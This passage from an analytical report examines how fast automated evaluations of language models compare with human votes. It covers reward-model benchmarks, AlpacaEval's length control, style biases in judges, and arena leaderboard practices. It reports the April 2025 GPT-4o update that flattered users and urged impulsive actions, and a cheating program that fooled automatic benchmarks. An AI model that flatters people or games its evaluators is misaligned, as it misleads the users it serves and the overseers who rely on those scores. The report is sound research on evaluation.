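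Even with a top-scoring reward model, PPO often failed to improve the assistant if the two came from different starting models. Changing the strength of the training penalty did not help. A quick test that scores reward models in isolation cannot detect this mismatch, and Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in other reward-model benchmarks. They advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

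The more recent *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also found weak agreement, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37 when it compared three benchmarks for personal preferences with results from best-of-n and PPO. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.37 from zero.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports no correlation between reward models' accuracy and the alignment scores of assistants trained on their labels. The paper's 70-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. Llama 3 8B trained on its labels had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 40.6%, compared with 44.5% when the labels came from a 2-billion-parameter reward model with a simple penalty for long answers. Without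 length control, however, the larger reward model's labels produced the higher win rate, 49.6% to 40.2%.

As that last reversal shows, these follow-up studies are a limited check on fast scores because they tested whether one fast score predicts another. Malik and colleagues measured their trained models with automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, and Shinoda and colleagues used AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Both studies extend the experiment by Frick and colleagues without replicating its human vote.

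### SimPO in the arena

Reward models supply training data, but much of the research on preference optimisation concerns the training loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a variant of DPO that leaves out the starting model:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(better) / L(better) − log π(worse) / L(worse) ] − γ )

L is the length of an answer in tokens, so the loss compares the average log-probability per token, which is close to the quantity that guides a model's text generation. The constant γ is the margin by which the better answer has to beat the worse one. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO and seven other methods in all four main training set-ups.

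The researchers built their best model by training Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on answers labelled by ArmoRM, the reward model that produced a small, uncertain gain in the nine-model experiment. Training took about 100 minutes on eight processors. They "relied solely on automated metrics" during development, then entered the finished model in the arena to see whether users agreed.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Arena rank, 16 September 2024 |
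|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 38.1% | 40.8% | 36th |
| The same model after DPO | 67.8% | 65.4% | 58.9% | None reported |
| The same model after SimPO | 72.4% | 65.9% | 59.1% | 25th |

The SimPO model also improved in the human vote, rising 11 places to become the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Meng and colleagues give ranks, not ratings. AlpacaEval put the model far above a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which had a length-controlled win rate of 55.0%. According to the researchers' slides on *SimPO*, arena users put the model about level with Gemma-2-27B-it, a larger model from the same family.

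The votes show that another round of preference optimisation on this data improved Gemma, but they do not show that SimPO is better than DPO. The *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* lists almost the same raw win rate and Arena-Hard score for the DPO version, and only the length-controlled figure clearly separates the two. The researchers report no arena result for the DPO version, so DPO might have moved Gemma up just as far.

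Selecting a model by a judge's score can make it worse at other tasks, as happened with an earlier SimPO model. Users complained that the SimPO team's Llama 3 models had become worse on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The team retrained the model at several learning rates and found that the rate used for the released version gave the best AlpacaEval score and the worst mathematics score.

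| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K, mathematics | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.000001 (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

GSM8K and MMLU are also quick to run, so catching this problem did not require slower evaluation. The Gemma models did not have the problem, and changing their learning rate made little difference.

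### How large a difference has to be

Meng and colleagues noticed that the gaps between loss functions narrowed when they used a stronger reward model to label the training data. On Llama 3, DPO and SimPO then both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. Comparisons between DPO variants therefore often depend on small differences.

Even among released models, which differ more from one another, fast scores track human votes less closely than they used to. Liu and colleagues compared benchmark scores for 23 models with the arena's style-corrected ranking from April 2025. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a rank correlation of 0.75 with that ranking, down from the 0.98 reported a year earlier for a different set of models. The correlation was 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.92 for IFEval, which needs no judge.

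The benchmarks agree with the arena mostly because they separate strong models from weak ones. Among the ten models that the arena ranked highest, the correlation is about 0.16 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.34 for Arena-Hard. Ten models give only a rough estimate, and Liu and colleagues caution that the arena is not a true gold standard. Still, a developer working near the top of the table could not rely on either benchmark to choose between closely ranked models.

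The evidence supports using fast scores to find large improvements and discard clear failures among otherwise similar models, but not to choose between two good training losses whose scores differ by a point or two. It doesn't show whether relying on fast scores in those close cases leads to the wrong choice, because none of these teams asked people to compare two competing versions of DPO. Frick and colleagues could have measured the difference in win rate between the DPO and SimPO versions of Gemma to within about one percentage point in six days if they had used all 12,190 of their votes on those two models.

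## Length and style as targets of training

Human votes on competing training methods are scarce, but researchers can identify which qualities language-model judges favour and check whether trained models moved towards them. Length is the easiest of these qualities to measure. AlpacaEval's maintainers changed how they accounted for length in spring 2024, while developers were competing on the leaderboard, and the change showed who had benefited from the old scoring.

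### One extra sentence in the prompt

Dubois and colleagues tested how much length alone could change an AlpacaEval score. They had the same models answer the benchmark's 805 instructions three times: normally, with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Brief: raw | Brief: length-controlled | Normal: raw | Normal: length-controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: length-controlled |
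|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo is the benchmark's baseline, so the first row compares its answers with its own normal ones. One sentence in the prompt moved its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, and few changes to a training method bring a gain that large. Claude 2.1 normally scored below Mixtral, but its detailed answers scored six points above Mixtral's normal ones.

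AlpacaEval's developers knew that the judge preferred long answers. They did not correct for this at first because their data showed that people had a similar preference. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they found that systems could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

### How length control works

The correction is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for outcomes with two possible values. It predicts the judge's preference on each instruction from three terms:

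chance of winning = logistic( model term + length term + instruction term )

model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ · tanh( (L_m − L_b) / s )

instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The logistic function, written as σ in the DPO loss, maps 0 to 50%. The subscripts m and b stand for the new model and the baseline.

The model term is the difference in overall quality between the model and the baseline, as rated by the judge. In the length term, L_m and L_b are the lengths of their answers, and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so once the model's answer is much longer than the baseline's, adding more words hardly changes the term. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this particular model depend on length. In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values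 allow the two models to respond differently to difficulty. This term mainly makes the other estimates more precise.

The software computes the length-controlled win rate by setting the regression's length term to zero and averaging the predicted win probabilities over all 805 instructions. If two models are equally good but one's longer answers add 0.6 to its log-odds of winning, its raw win rate is about 65% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%. Because the regression uses verdicts the judge has already given, correcting the whole leaderboard required no new judgements.

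Length control reduced the spread of scores across the three prompts from 25% of their average to 10%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that length influenced arena voters less than it influenced the judge. The evidence for this increase is moderate, because chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time.

The correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the poor results to the answers' shortness and raised the score to 25.9%. The published version discourages large values of φ, which lowered the score to 12.2%.

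A more basic objection is that longer answers may deserve some of their extra wins. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of judge benchmarks, which found that longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information. Its proposed remedy was to compare each answer with a baseline answer of similar length instead of correcting the score afterwards. Both methods compare models at a given length, but neither can establish how long an answer should be.

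### Who lost places in spring 2024

The new scoring works as a natural experiment because it changed the ranking but not the models, their answers or the judge's verdicts. The table shows part of the 19 March 2024 leaderboard. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length, in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
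| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | +5 |
| Yi-34B trained with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral, trained with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Snorkel AI's Mistral, trained with DPO | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |

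All three models at the bottom of the table ranked above Claude 3 Opus under the old scoring but trailed it by about ten points under the new one. Dubois and colleagues reported that the biggest drops in rank were among open models trained on preferences, and called this "consistent with the hypothesis" that open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

The pattern has exceptions. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, also an open model, gained five places. Guanaco 13B, whose developers trained it only on example answers, fell 12 places, but scores near the bottom of the leaderboard are so close together that a drop of half a point was enough to move it down that far.

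The long answers could also have come from training with PairRM, a small reward model from AI2 that appears in the full leaderboard names of all three models that fell eight places. If PairRM favours long answers, training on its choices would lengthen a model's answers even if nobody had looked at AlpacaEval.

Snorkel AI, which helps companies develop training data, described how this happened to its own model in *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024). Its researchers had an open Mistral model write several answers to each prompt, ranked the answers with PairRM, and used DPO to train the model on the best and the worst. They then repeated the process with the improved model. In January 2024, the resulting model took second place behind GPT-4, more than seven points ahead of the next competitor, and stayed there for over a month.

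The researchers noticed that both AlpacaEval and their reward model gave long answers higher scores, and that their model had learned to write long answers. They asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust scores for length. The adjustment lowered their model's score by almost five points, and by April the model was in 12th place, partly because newer models had overtaken it.

Snorkel AI chose DPO because it was more stable than reinforcement learning and needed less computing power, so the leaderboard does not explain the choice of algorithm. The company used PairRM to rank answers because most companies can't afford to have people do it. The length bias came from the reward model, and because AlpacaEval had the same bias, the result looked like a large improvement. Lambert's team at AI2 ran the same risk. Even so, Snorkel's researchers detected the problem, and the maintainers corrected the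 leaderboard within about three months of the model's debut.

### Training methods that account for length

Some researchers had begun to address length before AlpacaEval did. By early 2024, several groups had tried to train reward models whose scores did not depend on it. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) brought the idea to DPO by adding one term to the loss:

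loss = −log σ( DPO's usual difference + α · (length of better answer − length of worse answer) )

The "usual difference" is the expression inside σ in DPO's loss. The added term is positive when the better answer is longer and negative when it is shorter. A positive term lowers the loss, so the model learns less from pairs where the better answer is longer than from pairs where it is shorter. The constant α sets the strength of this effect. Later papers call this method R-DPO.

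SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length instead. Every additional word lowers an answer's total log-probability, so a loss based on totals has to raise the probability of long answers especially strongly when they are preferred. Meng and colleagues found that without the division, SimPO produced long, repetitive text. On one Mistral model, removing it cut the length-controlled win rate from 32.1% to 19.1% and the raw win rate from 34.8% to 19.7%. The division therefore improved even the raw win rate, which favours long answers, so it cannot have been only an adaptation to length control.

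Their comparison of methods comes close to the test proposed at the start, because it covers variants of DPO that are about equally easy to use. CPO, like SimPO, simplifies DPO, but its loss does not adjust for length. On the same Mistral model, CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.9% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
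| R-DPO | 24.5% | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| CPO | 28.8% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| SimPO | 34.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

A team choosing between DPO and CPO would pick CPO if it used raw win rate and DPO if it used length-controlled win rate, although both come from the same answers and the same judge. Among the nine methods in the full comparison, CPO ranks second on raw win rate and eighth on length-controlled win rate. CPO ranks first on Arena-Hard, which then had no length penalty.

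This reversal occurred in only one of the four main set-ups. In the other three, DPO beat CPO on all of these scores. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty, trailed DPO by an average of 0.3 points across the four set-ups on the older raw score and led by 0.8 points on the newer length-controlled score. Neither difference is large enough to rule out noise.

Length control changed what researchers advertised. Meng and colleagues reported length-controlled win rates as a headline result and listed "minimal length exploitation" among SimPO's three main properties. The SimPO version of Gemma also rose in the arena, so the improvement was not only in presentation. Still, the timing fits the idea that researchers develop what the current score rewards, including after someone corrects the score.

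### Tone, facts and the Arena-Hard score

Judges can favour features other than length. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took the answers of a Llama 3 8B model that scored well on Arena-Hard, altered them all in the same way, and had a GPT-4o-mini judge rescore them.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
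| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |

A factual error counted against the model far less than a bad tone did. The comparison is not quite even, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error changed a single fact. A small judge model may also have missed the error, in which case the result would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for style. People would probably dislike obnoxious answers too, but the researchers did not ask people to judge them.

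They also had four judges rate answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict. Across models, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* and found that most pairs of criteria correlated at above 0.93, so the judges were hardly distinguishing between them. This is a reason not to read too much into the style figure, because a judge with a general impression of an answer will give it similar marks for style, correctness and completeness, and any of the three will then seem to explain the verdict. The criteria also left much of the verdict unexplained, from 26% of the variation for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for one open reasoning model. Arena-Hard's software hid this uncertainty when it converted the verdicts into ratings,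 because the resulting ranking looked almost perfectly stable.

Feuer and colleagues provide more direct evidence on training in their 2024 study. They combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into one large test, SOS-Bench, and used it to measure Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO. The models differed in their fine-tuning data, and all the DPO training used UltraFeedback.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
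|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO raised the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score by 22.8 points. Its safety score rose by 5.0 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3, and its world knowledge score fell by 1.8, with a margin of about 0.5. Instruction following rose by 1.9, which is within the margin of about 3.5. The model had become clearly safer on these tests, so the judge was not rewarding style alone. But a team that saw only the Arena-Hard score would have missed the loss of knowledge, which occurred in all three models.

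Before DPO, the Magpie model scored four times as high on Arena-Hard as the Tülu model, yet the Tülu model was ahead on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. A team choosing its fine-tuning data by the Arena-Hard judge's scores would have picked Magpie, even though Tülu did better on SOS-Bench. Feuer and colleagues also found that the amount of fine-tuning data and the variety of its prompts best predicted SOS-Bench scores, but Arena-Hard scores did not follow this pattern. Developers who relied on Arena-Hard would have had reason to work on preference optimisation when more and better fine-tuning data might have helped more, though the study doesn't establish what any team decided.

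SOS-Bench also has limitations. It contains no open-ended requests, so if DPO made the models' explanations clearer or more useful, only the judge's scores could have shown it.

In the most extreme failure, a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt scored 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*).

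### How much of this taste people share

Human votes may not have led developers to better methods, as figures from Feuer and colleagues suggest. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Chatbot Arena correlated with those two at 0.68 and 0.65. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the order of the correlations makes sense if voters favor some of the same qualities as Arena-Hard's judge and give more weight to correctness. Chatbot Arena's operators later added their own correction for style.

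Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared human and model preferences more directly. They rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models and three commercial language-model judges compared the same kinds of pairs. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

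How often the models disagreed with people depended heavily on the feature. Reward models chose the list-like answer in 89.5% of cases, but people liked lists too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about 50%.

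The reward models' preferences may come partly from human choices in their training data. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learns "lists are usually better" can apply that rule far more consistently than any person does. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the disagreement to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one. The reward models' RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only RewardBench would hardly have noticed the improvement.

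### Newer judges with different preferences

Judge models have changed since 2024, and their biases no longer all run in the same direction. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it chose the other answer.

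| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type, to plain prose with the same content. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is too small to rule out a stronger human preference for formatting, but the gap is wide. Length control does not correct this bias, although Dubois and colleagues note that one could add a formatting term to the regression.

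Reward models also differ in the direction of their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. An older model, based on DeBERTa, was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise, no better than guessing. A newer model from AI2 scored 56% and 81%, and three other newer models also did better when the correct solution was concise. Training on these newer models' choices could shorten answers too much, just as PairRM lengthened them.

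Even where a length bias remains, removing it may expose another bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 newspaper articles on science, and four others, one of which had also written summaries, compare the results. When the judges picked a winner, they chose the longer summary 74% of the time. The researchers then made the models revise their summaries until nearly all were close to a tenth of the article's length, and the figure dropped to 57%. With little left to distinguish the summaries, the order of presentation became important. One judge, when forced to choose, reversed its verdict on 53% of pairs after the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. The researchers did not compare the verdicts with human ones, and they note that earlier research found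 that people also favour longer summaries.

### Whether speed was the problem

These biases come from the judges' preferences, not directly from fast scoring. A judge with the same preferences that took a week over each verdict would favour the same methods, and some of those preferences came from people. SOS-Bench, which exposed the loss of knowledge, also runs automatically, as does length control. Because Dubois and colleagues had stored verdicts for more than 120 models, they could try several corrections and immediately see how each changed the leaderboard. Repeating thousands of human comparisons under new instructions would have taken far longer.

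Fast evaluation makes a bias easier to exploit. Snorkel's training loop worked because PairRM could rank as many answers as the researchers wanted to generate. But for length and style, the main problem seems to be what the scores measured, while speed determined how quickly developers ran into it and how quickly others could fix it.

Slow human judgements can also improve the scores of a fast automated judge. *A CalLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses existing human preferences to find the kinds of comparison where a judge is regularly overconfident or underconfident, then adjusts the judge's later verdicts. Length control estimates the verdict for answers of equal length, while this method aims to match the judge's preference for length to people's. On five sets of comparisons, it reduced the judge's length-related error by a median of about 60%, compared with at most 22% for the other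 methods tested, including length control. On a large set of arena votes, the judge's agreement with voters rose from about 63% to 68%.

This correction requires people to vote only once, and the corrected judge remains fast. But it may miss errors that don't appear in the votes, and a new training method could produce answers unlike any that people have compared. Developers would then need fresh votes on the new answers, or they could repeat the mistake of AlpacaEval's designers, who assumed that a bias people shared was safe to leave in.

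## Released models for which fast measures and slower judgement disagreed

Companies seldom explain how they chose a model for release unless the release went badly, so the best-documented cases are failures. These cases can show how a measure misled a company, but not how often that happens. Two of the best-known failures date from April 2025, and in both, the misleading signals came at least partly from people.

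### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

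In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. The model update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal.

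Before the launch, the company had run several kinds of checks.

| Check | What it involved | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test | A small group of users; thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some felt that it was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
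| Test for flattery | None in the release process | No result |

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' vague concern was reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was to let automatic evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, was more sympathetic. He estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and wrote that odd-seeming models are common and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but it has not said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether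 following testers' hunches would be a good policy in general or would have been right only in this case.

A user can rate a flattering answer within seconds but may need weeks to discover that its advice was bad, and this was the delay that mattered in this case. Any evaluation based on first reactions will miss the problem, whether a person or a program does the judging, and an evaluation that does measure it has to be slow. The case fits poorly with a contrast between fast automated measures and slow human judgement, because the A/B test recorded the choices of real users. OpenAI also doesn't say how long any of the checks took, so the testers may well have reached their opinion before the A/B test ended.

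The A/B test was also a weak check on the new reward signal because it counted the same kind of thumbs ratings. Any bias towards agreement in those ratings would affect the signal and the test alike, just as AlpacaEval and PairRM both favoured long answers.

However, people do not always prefer flattery. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, human raters chose the flattering answer only about half the time, far less often than language-model judges did. ChatGPT's users may have pushed the model toward flattery that paid raters might have resisted because the users were being flattered themselves, while the raters in the experiment were presumably reading flattery addressed to somebody else.

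OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to treat problems with personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had said in its first account that it would revise how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Such feedback takes longer to collect than a thumbs-up, so OpenAI was accepting a slower measure to get one closer to what it wanted.

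### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in the same month. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, this version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People could not download this version. When the arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd, The Decoder (2025) reported on 12 April.

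The arena's operators said, in a statement that Willison also quoted, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder observed that its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and took this as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the benchmark. This is an inference about motive, and a company could also make a chatty, cheerful model because it thinks customers will enjoy using one.

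The 30-place difference shows that versions of one model can do very differently with voters, but it doesn't show which version was more useful. Ranks also exaggerate differences, because many neighbouring models scored nearly the same. The Decoder pointed out that an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time.

This case is notable for research on alignment methods because the misleading measure was the arena itself, which researchers use to check fast scores. Meta appears to have optimised for it directly.

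### Choosing the best of many private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how companies could do this, using combined data on about two million arena battles between January 2024 and April 2025. It counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately in the main arena and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants in the main arena in early 2025, and academic labs had none.

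A company that publishes only its best-scoring variant gains both from lucky votes and from any real preference voters have for it. The study's estimate of this gain differed sharply from the arena's, partly because the two estimates measured different things.

The researchers simulated a company choosing among variants of differing quality. They report a gain of roughly 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of the results but about 50 points from 20 in their main text, and they do not explain the discrepancy. Arena replied that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

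The selection model supports Arena's figure as an estimate of luck alone. If 50 identical models each receive 3,000 votes against equal opponents, each rating has a standard error of about six points. The highest-rated model will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points, and somewhat less if many votes are draws. With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, luck would add about 22 points. New votes remove this error but not a real preference for the winning variant. Arena argued that they shouldn't remove that preference, because a good benchmark helps companies find their best model. Whether the winner is the best model depends on how well the votes measure quality.

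The researchers also ran a small test in the real arena. Most of them work at Cohere, which develops language models and competes on the leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, and the 17-point gap is indeed about what chance would produce.

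Their other comparison, which is more relevant to choosing between training methods, involved two versions of a larger model. Both had been strong candidates for release on Cohere's internal measures, and each did slightly better on some benchmarks and slightly worse on others. Arena voters rated them 1097 and 1059, which means the higher-rated version would win about 55% of votes between the two. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, but the researchers describe the scores as extremes, so chance may have played a larger part. This is a rare example of human voters separating two finalists that were nearly level on a company's own measures, though it doesn't establish that the version they preferred was the better model.

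### Training on arena conversations

Companies with models in the arena also receive the prompts that visitors send to those models, and companies with more variants receive more prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Companies can partly predict future test prompts from these, because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

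The researchers estimated how useful such data is by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from arena battles. A language-model judge then compared the three models' answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
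| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to the arena and did not carry over to general ability. Arena answered that the experiment is not evidence about the live leaderboard because Arena-Hard involves no human votes.

Arena's objection is fair, and the MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks. An assistant and its base model get nearly the same MMLU score, so the score would likely stay flat whether the arena data taught the model to be more helpful or only to please the judge. A better test would have used open-ended requests from a different group of people.

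### What the arena changed

The arena's rules now deal with the main problem in the Llama 4 case. A company that wants a model ranked before public release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Since 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has also marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release, which reduces the advantage from lucky votes.

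*The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended two stricter rules, permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting each company to about three variants at once, but Arena adopted neither. Companies can still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the scores privately, along with conversation data to help improve their models. The new rules make the published rankings more accurate, but companies are still free to select models by votes.

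### Correcting votes for style

The arena had already started to correct for some of the qualities that win votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model that turns votes into ratings:

chance that A beats B = σ( a − b + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γ₃s₃ + γ₄s₄ )

As before, a and b are the two models' scores. The four s terms measure how the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The software uses the votes to estimate how strongly each difference sways people (γ). For length, s₁ is the difference divided by the combined length of the two answers, so an answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. The scores a and b then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

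Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. A developer who compared methods by uncorrected votes could therefore have made the same mistake as one who used AlpacaEval before it controlled for length, even though votes take longer and cost more to collect.

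After models on the site became more emotionally expressive, Arena tested a version of the correction that also controlled for the number of emojis and for tone, which a Google model classified. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Meta's experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. This suggests that style contributed to Maverick's second place, but not that it explains the whole difference between the experimental and released versions.

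As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the method can overcorrect, like length control, because step-by-step answers are both longer and more likely to be right. The right correction also varies by task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard and returned to uncorrected ratings there while it studied the difference.

### Faster votes for developers

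Human votes used to be too slow for routine development, but LMArena now has a commercial reason to speed them up. When it announced a redesigned site in April 2025, it wrote that AI companies wanted its evaluations "to speed up model development". By then, it had run more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models (LMArena, 2025). Only a few of those models became controversial, which is one reason not to judge the practice by Llama 4 alone.

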